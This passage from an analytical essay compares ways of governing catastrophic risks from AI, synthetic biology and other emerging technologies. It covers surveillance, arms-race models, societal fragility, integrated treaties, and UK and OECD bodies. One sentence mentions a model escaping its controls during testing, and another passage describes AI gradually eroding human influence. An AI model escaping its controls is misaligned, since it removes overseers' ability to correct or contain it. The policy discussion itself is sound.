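Bostrom argues for general protection by ruling out the alternatives. Halting all technological development would mean ending invention almost everywhere, which he considers a catastrophe in itself. He favours slowing particular dangerous technologies, such as laser enrichment of uranium, and speeding up protective ones. But delay is not a lasting solution where protection remains much harder than destruction.

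Narrower controls fail for different reasons. Other people can rediscover secret information. Limits on materials work only if the materials are scarce. Deterrence does not stop someone who is willing to be caught, and one cautious developer makes little difference if careless ones follow. Changing people's motives would help less than it seems. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk of a type 1 disaster by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with a new weapon would take thousands of such people or only one.

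Bostrom is left with two remedies. Preventive policing would stop, with extremely high reliability, individuals and small groups from carrying out attacks. Global governance would make states cooperate even where they had strong reasons to refuse. Some dangers would require both. If one person could release a pathogen that killed billions, any state that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom also thinks governments may have to build these capacities before they need them, since treaties can take decades while a dangerous discovery might spread in days.

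The argument by elimination is weaker than it appears, because controls on nuclear material only have to work for that material, even though they are not a general solution. Bostrom accepts that targeted measures give partial protection, and for biology he suggests background checks, licences, and a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order. General capacities become necessary only if a technology arrives that no targeted measure can contain. As he says, the strength of his argument depends on how likely that is, and nobody has a good estimate.

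General capacities would not remove the need for specialists either. Police can intercept a dangerous experiment only if someone can tell it from a harmless one. In a type 0 case, where cooperating states are wrong about the physics, they need a better calculation.

### The danger of tyranny

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far preventive policing might go. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious activity, and officers watch the flagged recordings and can send police. If this cost about $140 per person each year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output.

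The obvious objection is that a government able to stop anyone from preparing an attack could also stop anyone from organising an opposition. Bostrom lists this danger and others. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority suppress unusual ways of life. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, people might never again be free to show that another system worked better. Even keeping a surveillance system on standby would make oppression more likely.

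He sets these dangers aside, explaining that they are already well known, that his silence does not imply they are minor, and that he is not judging the overall balance. A philosopher can divide the question this way, but a government that built the system would get its dangers along with its protection. His conditions offer little reassurance, because they do not require the global power to be legitimate. In theory, he says, a single superpower could meet them if it were strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

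In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) warn that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. They think scholars should not assume that the risk is acceptable before people with different moral views have deliberated about it. Bostrom's defenders can reply that in a truly vulnerable world every other choice would be worse. The disagreement therefore depends on how likely it is that a technology will appear which only near-total surveillance can contain, and how likely it is that such surveillance will end in lasting oppression. Both probabilities are guesses, but there are many historical examples of states misusing surveillance and none of a type 1 technology.

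Policing can also work against global governance. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments strong enough to tax, conscript and persuade whole populations. Greater control at home might therefore make a type 2a disaster more likely.

### Accidents among rivals

Danzig's version requires much less power. His *Technology Roulette* (2018), which he wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems together and draws on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems. He groups them because they are complex, opaque, novel and interactive. Nobody can foresee every combination of faults in a system with very many parts. Operators who cannot see how the system works may not notice it going wrong, and if it is new, they have few past failures to learn from. It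 may also interact with other systems, including an enemy's, that its designers never tested it with.

Danzig expects accidents, sabotage and what he calls emergent effects, which arise from how parts interact rather than from any one part. He concludes that the American national security establishment will lose control of what it creates a number of times.

This leads Danzig to question what military superiority can achieve. The United States seeks better technology partly to deter attacks, but deterrence does not prevent mistakes. Rivals soon acquire the same technology, often with lower safety standards and less money for safety. More systems then interact in more ways, so progress towards superiority tends to increase the risk of accidents. He also thinks that keeping a human "in the loop", to approve what a machine does, has little value and is becoming less useful.

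He assumes that some failures will happen, so he proposes that armed forces plan for the consequences and design systems that recover well. The insecurity of today's computers shows how hard it is to add such protection later. He also proposes that armed forces help their opponents avoid accidents, because a pathogen that escapes from a rival's laboratory can infect people anywhere. They could do this through agreed reporting systems, shared controls, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties.

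Some people who study accidents are less pessimistic than Danzig. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, describes a long debate between two schools. Normal accidents theory holds that the causes of accidents are built into systems that are highly complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part spreads quickly to others. High reliability theory holds that well-run organisations can operate dangerous systems for long periods with very few accidents. The safety records of civil aviation and nuclear power favour high reliability theory. Danzig's expectation is more convincing for new military systems, because they have short records and enemies want them to fail.

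*Machine Failing* also describes flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. One of its cases is the navigation system of the USS *John S. McCain*, a destroyer that collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. If faulty purchasing is the common cause, a defence ministry could reduce accidents across many kinds of weapon by changing its contracts and tests. Changing those is far easier than governing complexity in general.

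Danzig still wants the United States to move fast. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he argued that AI gives an important but temporary advantage to whoever first uses it to repair their own software and find weaknesses in an opponent's. This is consistent with his earlier report, in which he accepted the reasons for seeking superiority. But if every rival reasons this way, each has a motive to hurry.

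### How a race erodes safety

A simple model shows how hurry can make everyone worse off. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published it in 2013 as *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the model has three main variables:

- Capability, *c*, is a team's skill.
- Safety, *s*, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
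- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing, from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, know each other's capability, and have an enmity of 0.5. The leader considers a safety level of 0.6. If the follower accepts defeat, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. But the leader's score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the follower could win by setting its own safety just below 0.4, which would raise its expected payoff to almost 0.4. The follower has a reason to cut safety, so the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead.

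The pressure stops when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.4. Losing is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the follower. To win, it would have to set its safety just below 0.2, which is worth no more. The leader wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 60%. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, the general result is:

leader's safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity (to a maximum of 1)

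| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

If both teams in the example could commit to full safety, the leader would still win. Its expected value would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. Neither team wants the danger, and both would benefit from an agreement they could trust.

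Secrecy makes the race safer in this model, even though many people list it among the shared drivers of danger. A team that cannot see how close its rival is has less reason to cut safety to match it. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the average lead is one third, and the average chance of disaster rises to about 67%.

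The model shows how a race could produce disaster, but it leaves out too much to be of more than a little help in estimating how often real races do. Capabilities are fixed, so teams cannot invest, learn, merge or steal. They run a single race, so they cannot build a reputation for keeping promises. All of them judge the danger correctly, and no government, customer or insurer can punish the reckless. Precautions never help a team win, whereas in reality an airline with a good safety record may attract passengers.

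It also describes only one kind of competition. AI developers may race to be first, but DNA suppliers who skip screening do so to keep costs down. A few leading AI developers could agree among themselves, as some 2026 proposals to pace AI development envisage, but many suppliers competing on price need a rule that binds them all. "Racing" is therefore a shared driver only in a loose sense, and an official would have to know the industry to choose the remedy.

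### Fragile societies

Other scholars begin with the society that a disaster strikes. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper they first presented in 2016, complain that research on human extinction concentrates on spectacular hazards such as asteroids, engineered pandemics and hostile AI. They treat risk as the product of its three parts:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

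If any of the three is zero, the risk is zero. Some hazards, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet, are so extreme that vulnerability hardly matters. For most others, weaknesses in society help determine whether a shock becomes a catastrophe.

Reducing a weakness that several hazards share can lower the total risk more than eliminating one of the hazards. Suppose three hazards each have a 1% chance of occurring in a given year, and fragile food supplies would turn any of them into a catastrophe half the time. The total risk of catastrophe is about 1.5% a year. Eliminating one hazard reduces it to 1%. Halving the fragility of food supplies reduces it to 0.75%, and would also give some protection against a fourth hazard that nobody had foreseen. The calculation assumes that all three hazards exploit the same weakness, which is often the main point in dispute. Stored food, for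 example, is useful after a nuclear war or a volcanic winter but does little against a cyberattack on banks.

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise, because the origin affects what law can do about them. Some come with human existence, such as the need for food and air. Others exist because nobody has acted, such as the lack of a warning system for very large volcanic eruptions. A third group results from careless action, such as the worldwide use of computer chips with the same security flaws. Governments maintain a fourth group on purpose, so better engineering will not remove it. Intelligence agencies keep some software flaws secret so that they can exploit them, and nuclear states have kept missiles ready to launch on the warning of fallible sensors because readiness strengthens deterrence.

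People also accept exposure to hazards for good reasons. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions on rebuilding New Orleans, although the city remained unsafe even with better flood defences. Residents value their homes, history and livelihoods as well as their safety.

Liu and colleagues fear that success against individual hazards can produce only "symbolic" safety. A government might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war and then see its society collapse from internal conflict or ecological damage. They admit that, under their own approach, attempts to repair vulnerabilities may create new ones, and that a wider view of risk makes it harder to design a response.

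Cremer and Kemp make a related criticism of how scholars choose priorities. They would ask how much a process such as climate change raises the overall chance of extinction, and by what routes, rather than whether it could kill everyone by itself. They argue that hazards combine with one another and with weaknesses in society. A moderate volcanic eruption, for example, could have catastrophic effects if it disabled infrastructure on which many countries depend. They also add a fourth element to the formula, the response, because a badly chosen remedy can itself do harm.

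### Mapping what governments cover

Rhodes and Kemp examined whether anyone governs these shared weaknesses in a 2019 mapping for the Global Challenges Foundation. They counted treaties and international organisations as well as networks of experts, companies and campaign groups. They wanted to map the underlying drivers of catastrophe in addition to the eight hazards, so they started with factors that contributed to the collapse of earlier civilisations. They excluded factors they had already covered, such as war and disease, and those they considered too theoretical, such as the declining benefits of complexity, which left inequality and ecological collapse.

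They found the governance of vulnerabilities "far less developed" than that of hazards. No international regime directly governs inequality of income or wealth, and the nearest thing is a UN development goal without binding targets. The richest 1% held between 25% and 30% of the world's wealth in the 1980s and about 40% in 2016. For ecological collapse, by contrast, there are about 1,300 multilateral environmental agreements and more than 2,200 bilateral ones, but nitrogen, phosphorus, fresh water and airborne particles remain largely neglected.

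The finding only partly supports the case for governing shared causes. Neither driver is specific to technology, and Rhodes and Kemp did not examine racing or secrecy as drivers, so their study cannot show how well governments handle those. They also consider ozone depletion effectively governed, which supports governing technologies one at a time, because the treaties responsible deal with a defined group of chemicals.

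They also doubted whether the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction could manage global catastrophes, because its main framework concentrates on smaller, natural hazards. The office has since published *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a study of hazards that could grow into global or existential catastrophes and of the drivers behind them. The study broadened the range of hazards the office studies, but could not give the office authority over the governments and companies that create those drivers.

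### Losing influence by degrees

The causes described so far lead to an explosion, an outbreak or a collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that involves no such event. They argue that institutions have served people partly because institutions needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs human authors and audiences. If AI systems gradually take over these roles, people lose the bargaining power the roles gave them.

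Each step may make sense to whoever takes it. A company that refuses to replace staff may lose business to one that does, and a government that adopts AI slowly may fall behind its rivals. Effects in one institution then spread to others. Companies that need fewer workers can spend more on lobbying, while a state that draws its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to wage earners. People might eventually be unable to reverse the process, even if every machine did what its owner wanted. The structure resembles Bostrom's type 2b, in which many small acts add up, except that people lose power before they suffer any physical harm.

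Oil states are a rough precedent. Governments that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens, and many grant them few political rights. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, so institutions that are already strong can withstand the pressure. Voters might also use the law to keep their influence, and AI might help them monitor officials and companies. The mechanism is plausible, but its speed and strength remain unknown.

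This danger is unusual in the debate because it comes from a single technology, AI, so an AI regulator could claim responsibility for it. But testing individual models would reveal very little about it, and the remedies may lie in tax, competition, labour and election law, which no regulator of AI models controls.

### Where the lists disagree

Critics can fairly object that these scholars disagree about what the shared causes are. Some of the disagreement is harmless, because the scholars are explaining different things and a government can work on more than one cause. Racing, for example, leads someone to build a dangerous system too quickly, and fragile infrastructure lets its failure spread.

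Other disagreements are real conflicts. Bostrom would strengthen central authority, while critics of his remedy consider concentrated power a danger in itself. Liu and colleagues point out that AI surveillance could help catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian government repress its people, and it could make hidden nuclear forces easier to find. The remedy for a type 1 danger might therefore create a type 2a danger. Danzig wants rivals to share information, but in the racing model, knowledge of a rival's capability increases the risk. These two positions are compatible if rivals share accident reports and keep their progress secret, though a detailed accident report may reveal some of that progress.

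Weak coordination between states appears in nearly every version of the case, so it is the safest cause to begin with. But almost any unsolved international problem involves weak coordination, so the diagnosis is too general to help an official decide which agreement to seek or with whom.

### Who would own a shared cause

A second objection is that no department is responsible for shared causes. Danzig explained why this matters in an interview with ChinaTalk. The American army, navy, air force and space force each defend their own domain when the Pentagon divides money and promotions. Cyber operations have no separate force, so the Pentagon gives them too little weight. By the same reasoning, a cause that runs through several departments will get less weight than problems that have a department of their own. Danzig's work on shared accidents depended on private money. Open Philanthropy,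 a grant-making foundation, funded the 2018 report and later gave his think tank $400,352 to help him present such ideas to officials in the United States and abroad.

The objection describes the present accurately, but legislatures created the existing departments and can create others. Deciding where a new body's responsibilities end would be harder. An agency for inequality, racing and fragile infrastructure would cover most of what a government does. A body that coordinates without power can also be ineffective. Rhodes and Kemp found that the UN Environment Programme, which is supposed to coordinate environmental agreements, lacks the resources to do it well. Narrower tasks would be easier to assign. For example, one office could run an accident-reporting system with rival states, and another could check whether too many suppliers depend on the same software.

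### How anyone would know it worked

The last objection is that nobody could tell whether such a body had succeeded. Inspectors can measure missing nuclear material in kilograms, but there is no comparable measure of enmity between states. In the CNAS report, Danzig concedes that nobody can reliably estimate the risk of losing control. Disasters are also too rare to serve as a test. If the chance of a global catastrophe is 1% a year, the world has about a 90% chance of getting through a decade without one. If a new agency halves the risk, that figure rises to about 95%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the agency had worked.

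Bodies that govern one technology also have difficulty measuring risk, though less than a body that governs shared causes would. Nuclear inspectors measure material, which is an indirect guide to the chance of a nuclear war. A body that governs shared causes could also use indirect measures, such as how quickly a country restores electricity after a failure, or how many rivals report their accidents.

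Such measures can mislead. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' readiness for epidemics, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, though it rated no country fully prepared. Both then had more COVID-19 deaths per head than most rich countries. The index measured laboratories, plans and laws better than it measured whether leaders would use them or the public would cooperate. Power cuts, small outbreaks and false alarms happen often enough to expose such errors sooner, if someone records these events and compares them with the scores.

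## The case for one regime covering all emerging technologies

In December 2012 Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, attended several sessions on emerging technologies at the annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis. Each talk was nominally about one technology, usually synthetic biology or nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre), but Baum noticed that most of the ideas applied equally well to any other emerging technology. A month later, in *Seven Reasons For Integrated Emerging Technologies Governance*, Baum (2013) argued that a single regime for all of them would be more efficient and effective than several separate ones.

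A single regime for all emerging technologies is a middle position. It would still govern technologies, as separate regimes would, but it would also cover technologies nobody has invented yet.

### Shared methods

Four of Baum's reasons concern work that any technology regulator has to do, including forecasting. New technologies are hard to predict, but they all come from research and development, so one good forecasting team could serve every field. Governments already forecast this way. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, drew on 129 such exercises from 2020 to 2025 for its guide *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026).

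Regulators also have to weigh benefits against harms, because most new technologies are dual-use. Synthetic biology can produce a vaccine or a pathogen. Regulators must also decide when to apply the precautionary principle, which allows or requires them to act against a possible danger before scientists are certain of it. Baum thinks one team could become expert in such judgments and make them for each technology.

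His other two reasons in this group are relationships and politics. A regulator needs working relationships with companies, academics and campaign groups, and although each technology requires some of its own, regulators build them in similar ways. The politics are also similar across technologies. Campaigners want to prevent disasters, universities defend academic freedom, companies look for an advantage and laboratories look for funding, while many legislators know little science. Baum expects an integrated regime to go through all this once instead of once per technology.

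### Shared incentives

Baum's remaining reasons concern the people who develop technologies. He accepts that each technology poses a different risk, such as new pathogens or new toxic materials. But these risks all begin with research and development, whereas climate change results from the ordinary actions of people all over the world. A regulator of emerging technologies can therefore focus on a fairly small group of developers and learn how to deal with laboratories in general.

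Those laboratories have similar reasons for secrecy. It helps them publish, patent or sell first, and it keeps regulators away. Baum proposes one transparency standard and one monitoring method that protects trade secrets. He also proposes a single whistleblowing policy, because a researcher who sees a colleague building something dangerous in a secretive laboratory is in much the same position in any field.

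### How well the reasons fit large AI companies

Whistleblower protection fits AI companies best. In 2024 former employees of OpenAI revealed that they could have lost their shares in the company for criticising it after they left, and OpenAI then dropped the terms. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks. It does not protect a biologist with the same worry, and Baum wants to close gaps like this. But a bank clerk or a chemical engineer may need protection too, and a whistleblowing law for all employers would cover everyone without a special regime for new technologies.

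Secrecy is still a problem, but in a different form. Baum wanted to know which laboratories were developing which technologies. Governments now know who the leading AI developers are, but much less about what unreleased models can do. In late 2026 the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, suggested that AI developers must allow independent testing. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, answered that Britain might lose access to the best models if it forced developers to do this by law. If that fear keeps a government from enforcing a common transparency standard, the standard will be of little use to it.

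The claim that research drives the risk is only partly true of AI. Some dangers arise at the developer, such as a model escaping its controls during testing. Others depend on millions of people using AI, or on companies and governments replacing people with it, as in people's gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In Baum's terms, AI now resembles climate change as well as synthetic biology.

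The political argument has probably weakened most. One law is less work than several, but a law covering AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology would have to overcome opposition from all three industries at once. AI companies also have far more money and influence than the laboratories Baum had in mind.

### Wilson's treaty

In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), Grant Wilson designed a single treaty to cover several emerging technologies. It would start with bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, and apply only where they could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. States could add other technologies later without negotiating a new treaty each time. At the time, Wilson considered bioengineering the only immediate danger of the three.

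He wanted one treaty partly because he expected the technologies to merge. One of his examples is a weapon in which a nanoparticle carries an engineered organism and releases it when the particle detects certain genes in the victim. He wanted the treaty to be global because dangerous work can move to another country. The physicist Richard Seed had threatened to clone a human in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned human cloning.

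A body of experts with authority in every member state would run the system. Specialists in the three technologies would serve on it alongside lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society. Wilson's model was the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which writes and enforces rules under laws that Congress has passed. The experts could require permits, set safety rules for laboratories or ban a technology outright.

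States would act once the evidence gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk was unacceptable. Wilson's hypothetical example is swarms of tiny robots that search for oil underground. If the experts found such grounds, states would have to restrict the robots, and the developers would have to rebut the concern before continuing. Where nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster, states would still guard against the worst case if they could do so at modest cost. They might, for example, require an approved failsafe in any superintelligent AI with control over weapons.

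Wilson doubted that ordinary courts could handle such disputes. American federal judges generally admit scientific evidence only if someone can test it, and nobody can safely test a global catastrophe. He therefore suggested either national "science courts" or an international court to which citizens could bring cases. The treaty would also impose duties further down:

- Laboratories above a certain level of danger would register internationally, give notice of some experiments and open their records to inspectors.
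- Governments would keep the number of these laboratories low enough to oversee, and would pay for serious damage caused by their own poor regulation.
- Scientists would train in the risks of their field and report colleagues who broke professional rules, as lawyers must.
- DNA synthesizers would carry licences and electronic locators.
- Researchers would remove the most dangerous details from their papers before publication.

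Wilson's proposal is narrower than the global governance Bostrom describes, but it goes well beyond what states have accepted for nuclear energy. The experts would draft a resolution to add a technology or change the rules, and it would bind every member if a simple majority or two thirds of them approved. Wilson took the idea from the Montreal Protocol on ozone, whose members can tighten limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote. But adding a new chemical to that protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Wilson was asking states to give up more control over technologies they cannot yet foresee than they gave up over a known list of refrigerants and solvents.

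In an earlier, shorter version of his treaty article, Wilson (2012), in *Emerging Technologies*, assumed that countries would want a veto over the experts. The treaty article instead proposes letting a majority, or two thirds, of countries overrule them. This matters because if any one country could veto the experts' decisions alone, the regime would be weakest when a leading developer of the technology objected.

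### Finding a host

In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) considered who might bring about such a treaty and found drawbacks in every existing organisation.

| Possible host | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | The most common source of global treaties | Only states and certain UN bodies can put items on its agenda |
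| UN Economic and Social Council | Broad remit; more than 3,500 non-governmental organisations have consultative status | Produces few treaties |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Already works on genetic engineering and nanotechnology | Little money; AI falls outside public health; only one treaty by 2013 |
| UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural body | Has a commission on the ethics of science and technology | Usually prefers non-binding agreements |
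| OECD | Scientific and economic influence | 34 members in 2013, against 193 in the UN |
| UN Environment Programme | Experience of starting treaties, including those on ozone and hazardous waste | Engineered viruses and AI seem to fall outside its mandate |
| A new body | Could concentrate on emerging technologies and involve the other organisations | States would have to create it first |

Wilson and Baum thought a new body was perhaps the best option. It could first study the benefits, risks and ethics of emerging technologies, and later draft a treaty. They pointed to the International Union for Conservation of Nature, a network of governments and campaign groups that drafted the convention on trade in endangered species. They also warned of "treaty fatigue". Some poor countries cannot afford to administer more treaties, and some rich ones dislike international law or do not want to pay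 for more of it.

Since then, states have shown more interest in governing AI by itself. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, neither of which covers emerging technologies in general. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use his country's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek safeguards for AI alone. Reynolds, the business secretary, says no single country could legislate for the most advanced AI, because the developers are mainly in the United States and China. That supports Wilson's case for a global agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement should include nanotechnology.

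### Objections to a single body

Baum's seven reasons show that regulators of different technologies follow similar procedures, but not that they face similar dangers. For example, most of the concrete duties in Wilson's treaty come from biology, such as locators on DNA synthesizers and the strictest biological containment for the most dangerous pathogens. The treaty has few equivalents for AI, mainly firewalls and failsafes.

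The best reply is that procedures are a large part of what a new regulator has to build. If a new technology appeared, the integrated body would already have inspectors, legal powers and a channel for whistleblowers, and would need to add only technical knowledge. This is a good argument for a shared organisation, though technical knowledge is often the hardest part to acquire.

A body that covers every emerging technology may also lack deep knowledge of any of them. Wilson tried to prevent this by requiring special qualifications in at least one of the three technologies. The EPA also shows that a broad agency can have specialist knowledge, because it has separate offices for air, water, and chemicals and pesticides, which apply different laws. But an integrated regime built this way would contain much the same specialist units as separate regimes, so its advantage would be common management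 and easier communication between the units. That might still be valuable for cases that fall between two specialisms, such as the AI-designed DNA order.

The danger of a single point of failure is harder to answer. If the body were captured, and so served an industry instead of the public, the public would lose its protection from every technology at once. Suppose any regulator has a 10% chance of capture, whatever it covers, and that separate regulators are captured independently.

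| | At least one technology loses its protection | All three lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate regulators | 27% | 0.1% |
| One integrated regulator | 10% | 10% |

Defenders of integration can cite the first column. If failure in any one technology could cause a global catastrophe, it is safer to have fewer regulators that could be captured. Separate regulators are better where one can make up for another's failure, as when a biological regulator stops a DNA order that an AI regulator has missed. The assumption that a single regulator and separate ones are equally likely to be captured is also doubtful. Lobbyists would try harder to win over a single regulator of all the technologies, but it would also depend less on any one industry.

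### The OECD's framework

Several organisations already study many technologies together, as the US Office of Technology Assessment did for Congress until 1995, but none has powers like those in Wilson's treaty. The closest international example is the OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024), which rests on nearly the same observation as Baum's. It acknowledges that each technology has its own needs, but holds that many policy questions recur, such as how to weigh risks under uncertainty and how to govern technologies that span regulatory categories.

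The framework has five elements: guiding values, intelligence about future technologies, public engagement, adaptable regulation and international cooperation. Science ministers welcomed it in 2024, but it is not binding, and the OECD cannot inspect laboratories or punish governments that ignore it.

In practice, governments need a separate version of the framework for each field. The OECD has written a toolkit for neurotechnology, which covers devices that monitor or influence the brain, and has developed a tool with the WHO for health technologies. The OECD also explains that the framework's five elements will look different for quantum computing, whose risks are still largely speculative, than for synthetic biology, which industry already uses. The review *Anticipatory governance for responsible innovation in synthetic biology* (2026) found that countries were applying the principles unevenly.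 The framework is good evidence that officials can use the same methods across technologies, but it doesn't show whether a single regulator could cover them all.

### Britain's cross-technology bodies

Britain set up its Regulatory Horizons Council in 2019 to advise on regulating new technologies of all kinds. According to the Global Entrepreneurship Network's *Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO)*, many people criticised the original council as too easy for departments to ignore. In October 2025, the council became part of the Regulatory Innovation Office, a unit of the science department.

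*The Regulatory Horizons Council Charter* (2026) gives the council's advice more weight, though no legal force. The government has promised to accept or reject each recommendation publicly within three months and to explain any disagreement. But the government also sets the council's yearly programme, to which the council can suggest additions. Staff from the office help draft the council's reports. Even so, its report on quantum technologies led regulators to form a group to coordinate their work in that field.

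The Regulatory Innovation Office, founded in October 2024, cannot compel regulators to do anything. Its chairman, David Willetts, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that it offers regulators small grants, brings them together with companies and relies on support from ministers (*Regulators and growth*, 2026). About £1.5 million went towards a trial scheme at the Food Standards Agency that aims to halve the five-year approval time for foods grown from cells.

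Willetts also used drones as an example of what a broad view can add. The Civil Aviation Authority's job is to worry about drones colliding with aircraft. It has less reason to consider that using drones to inspect tall buildings and pylons could spare workers from climbing them, although falls are a leading cause of death at work. An office that looks beyond aviation can point out both risks.

Even the Regulatory Innovation Office chooses particular technologies to work on. It started with space, drones, engineering biology and AI in healthcare, and added robotics and defence technology in early 2026. That May it asked companies in all science and technology sectors which rules were holding them back, according to techUK's *Regulatory Innovation Office Opens Call for Business Insights on Regulatory Barriers* (2026).

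The office's purpose is also very different from Baum and Wilson's. The Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) describes its mission as making Britain the best place in the world to invest in new technologies and bring them to market. Wilson wanted developers to answer concerns before proceeding, whereas Willetts (2026), in *Regulation and innovation*, criticises the European Union for demanding proof of safety in advance. He acknowledges that established companies may capture regulatory policy, but replies that new technologies disrupt those companies. That reply fails if the new companies capture policy themselves, and the office relies on technology and start-up associations to tell it which rules need attention.

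In *Taming Leviathan*, Kingman and Vadera (2026) propose replacing the present arrangements with a statutory UK Innovation Office that would have stronger powers across all sectors. The government plans a Regulating for Growth Bill that would let it suspend or modify laws in any sector while companies test new products, and make the changes permanent if the tests succeed (*Regulatory sandboxes*, 2026). This power would cover nearly as many technologies as Wilson's treaty, but ministers would use it to lift restrictions, while Wilson's experts would mainly impose them.

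## The case for general law and rules about uses

Governments would need new bodies or new powers whether they governed technologies separately, governed the causes those technologies share or put them all under one regime. Supporters of general law think governments already have most of the powers they need. They argue that fraud and negligence are wrongs whatever tool a person uses, so a new tool seldom requires a new law. Others accept new laws but want them to cover what people do with a technology, and the resulting harm, rather than the technology itself. Both groups favour technology-neutral rules.

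### The law of the horse

Frank Easterbrook, an American federal judge, made the best-known statement of the case at a 1996 conference on internet law. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, he compared the subject to a law-school course on horses. Courts have decided many cases about people who bought horses, raced them or were kicked by them, but a student who read only those cases would learn little about the law of contracts and injuries used to decide them. Easterbrook also doubted that lawyers understood computers well enough to write special rules for them. He preferred clear general rules and property rights that would let people make their own bargains.

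The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that studying the internet did reveal something general. People's behaviour depends on law and also on social norms, prices and the design of the places where they act. A shop assistant can usually see that a customer is a child, so a ban on selling pornography to children works fairly well in a shop. Website operators in the 1990s could not tell how old their visitors were, so the same ban did little online. A legislature that wanted the same result had to change the design, for instance by requiring software that identified a user as a child.

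Lessig's point matters because many rules that never mention a technology still depend on one, so general law can fail when technology changes even if its wording has not dated. Crootof and Ard give the example of laws that make truck drivers rest, which serve no purpose if the truck drives itself. Similarly, an old rule of property law gave landowners all the air above their land, which was harmless until aircraft began to fly through it.

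*Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) argues that Easterbrook's view no longer suits AI, because AI systems are opaque, can change after release and now operate in hospitals, banks and courts. Some of its evidence is weak. A McDonald's system that got customers' orders wrong, for example, is an ordinary commercial failure. Another example supports rules about uses better than rules about AI, because a chatbot that answers customers' questions poses little risk until someone uses it to give mental health advice.

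### Why technology makes a poor target

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) agrees with Easterbrook that cases about technical objects have little in common. Nobody would learn business law by studying only technology companies. But the technologies that trouble lawyers all let people do things they could not do before. An electric can opener saves effort but raises no legal question, whereas in vitro fertilisation produced an embryo outside the body, which lawyers had never had to classify.

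Lawmakers should therefore ask what a technology has changed and which rules no longer fit. Bennett Moses developed this argument in *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013), which criticises "technology" as a regulatory target. If the concern is a loss of privacy, for example, it should not matter whether the intruder uses a drone or a ladder.

But Bennett Moses does not think careful drafting is enough. Legislators can write a statute that treats today's technologies equally, but they cannot foresee what later ones will do. When businesses adopted computers, for example, lawyers had to ask whether stored data satisfied old laws that required wills and some contracts to be in writing. She therefore looks for neutrality in the legal system as a whole, and her version of general law depends on courts, agencies and law-reform bodies to keep correcting the rules.

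Crootof and Ard complain that lawyers study each technology separately and argue over whether it is exceptional, so every new field repeats old debates. They sort the recurring questions into three kinds: whether and how an existing rule applies, whether a rule that applies still achieves its purpose, and which institution has the authority and competence to decide.

They also reject the common assumption that a technology-neutral rule is always better. A park could ban AK-47s, all guns, all weapons, or any activity that might hurt others. Each version covers more cases than the one before, but makes it harder for visitors to know what they may do. Precision is a separate choice, as these examples, mostly theirs, illustrate:

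| | Precise rule | Open standard |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-specific | No AK-47s in the park | People using leaf blowers must take reasonable steps to limit the disturbance |
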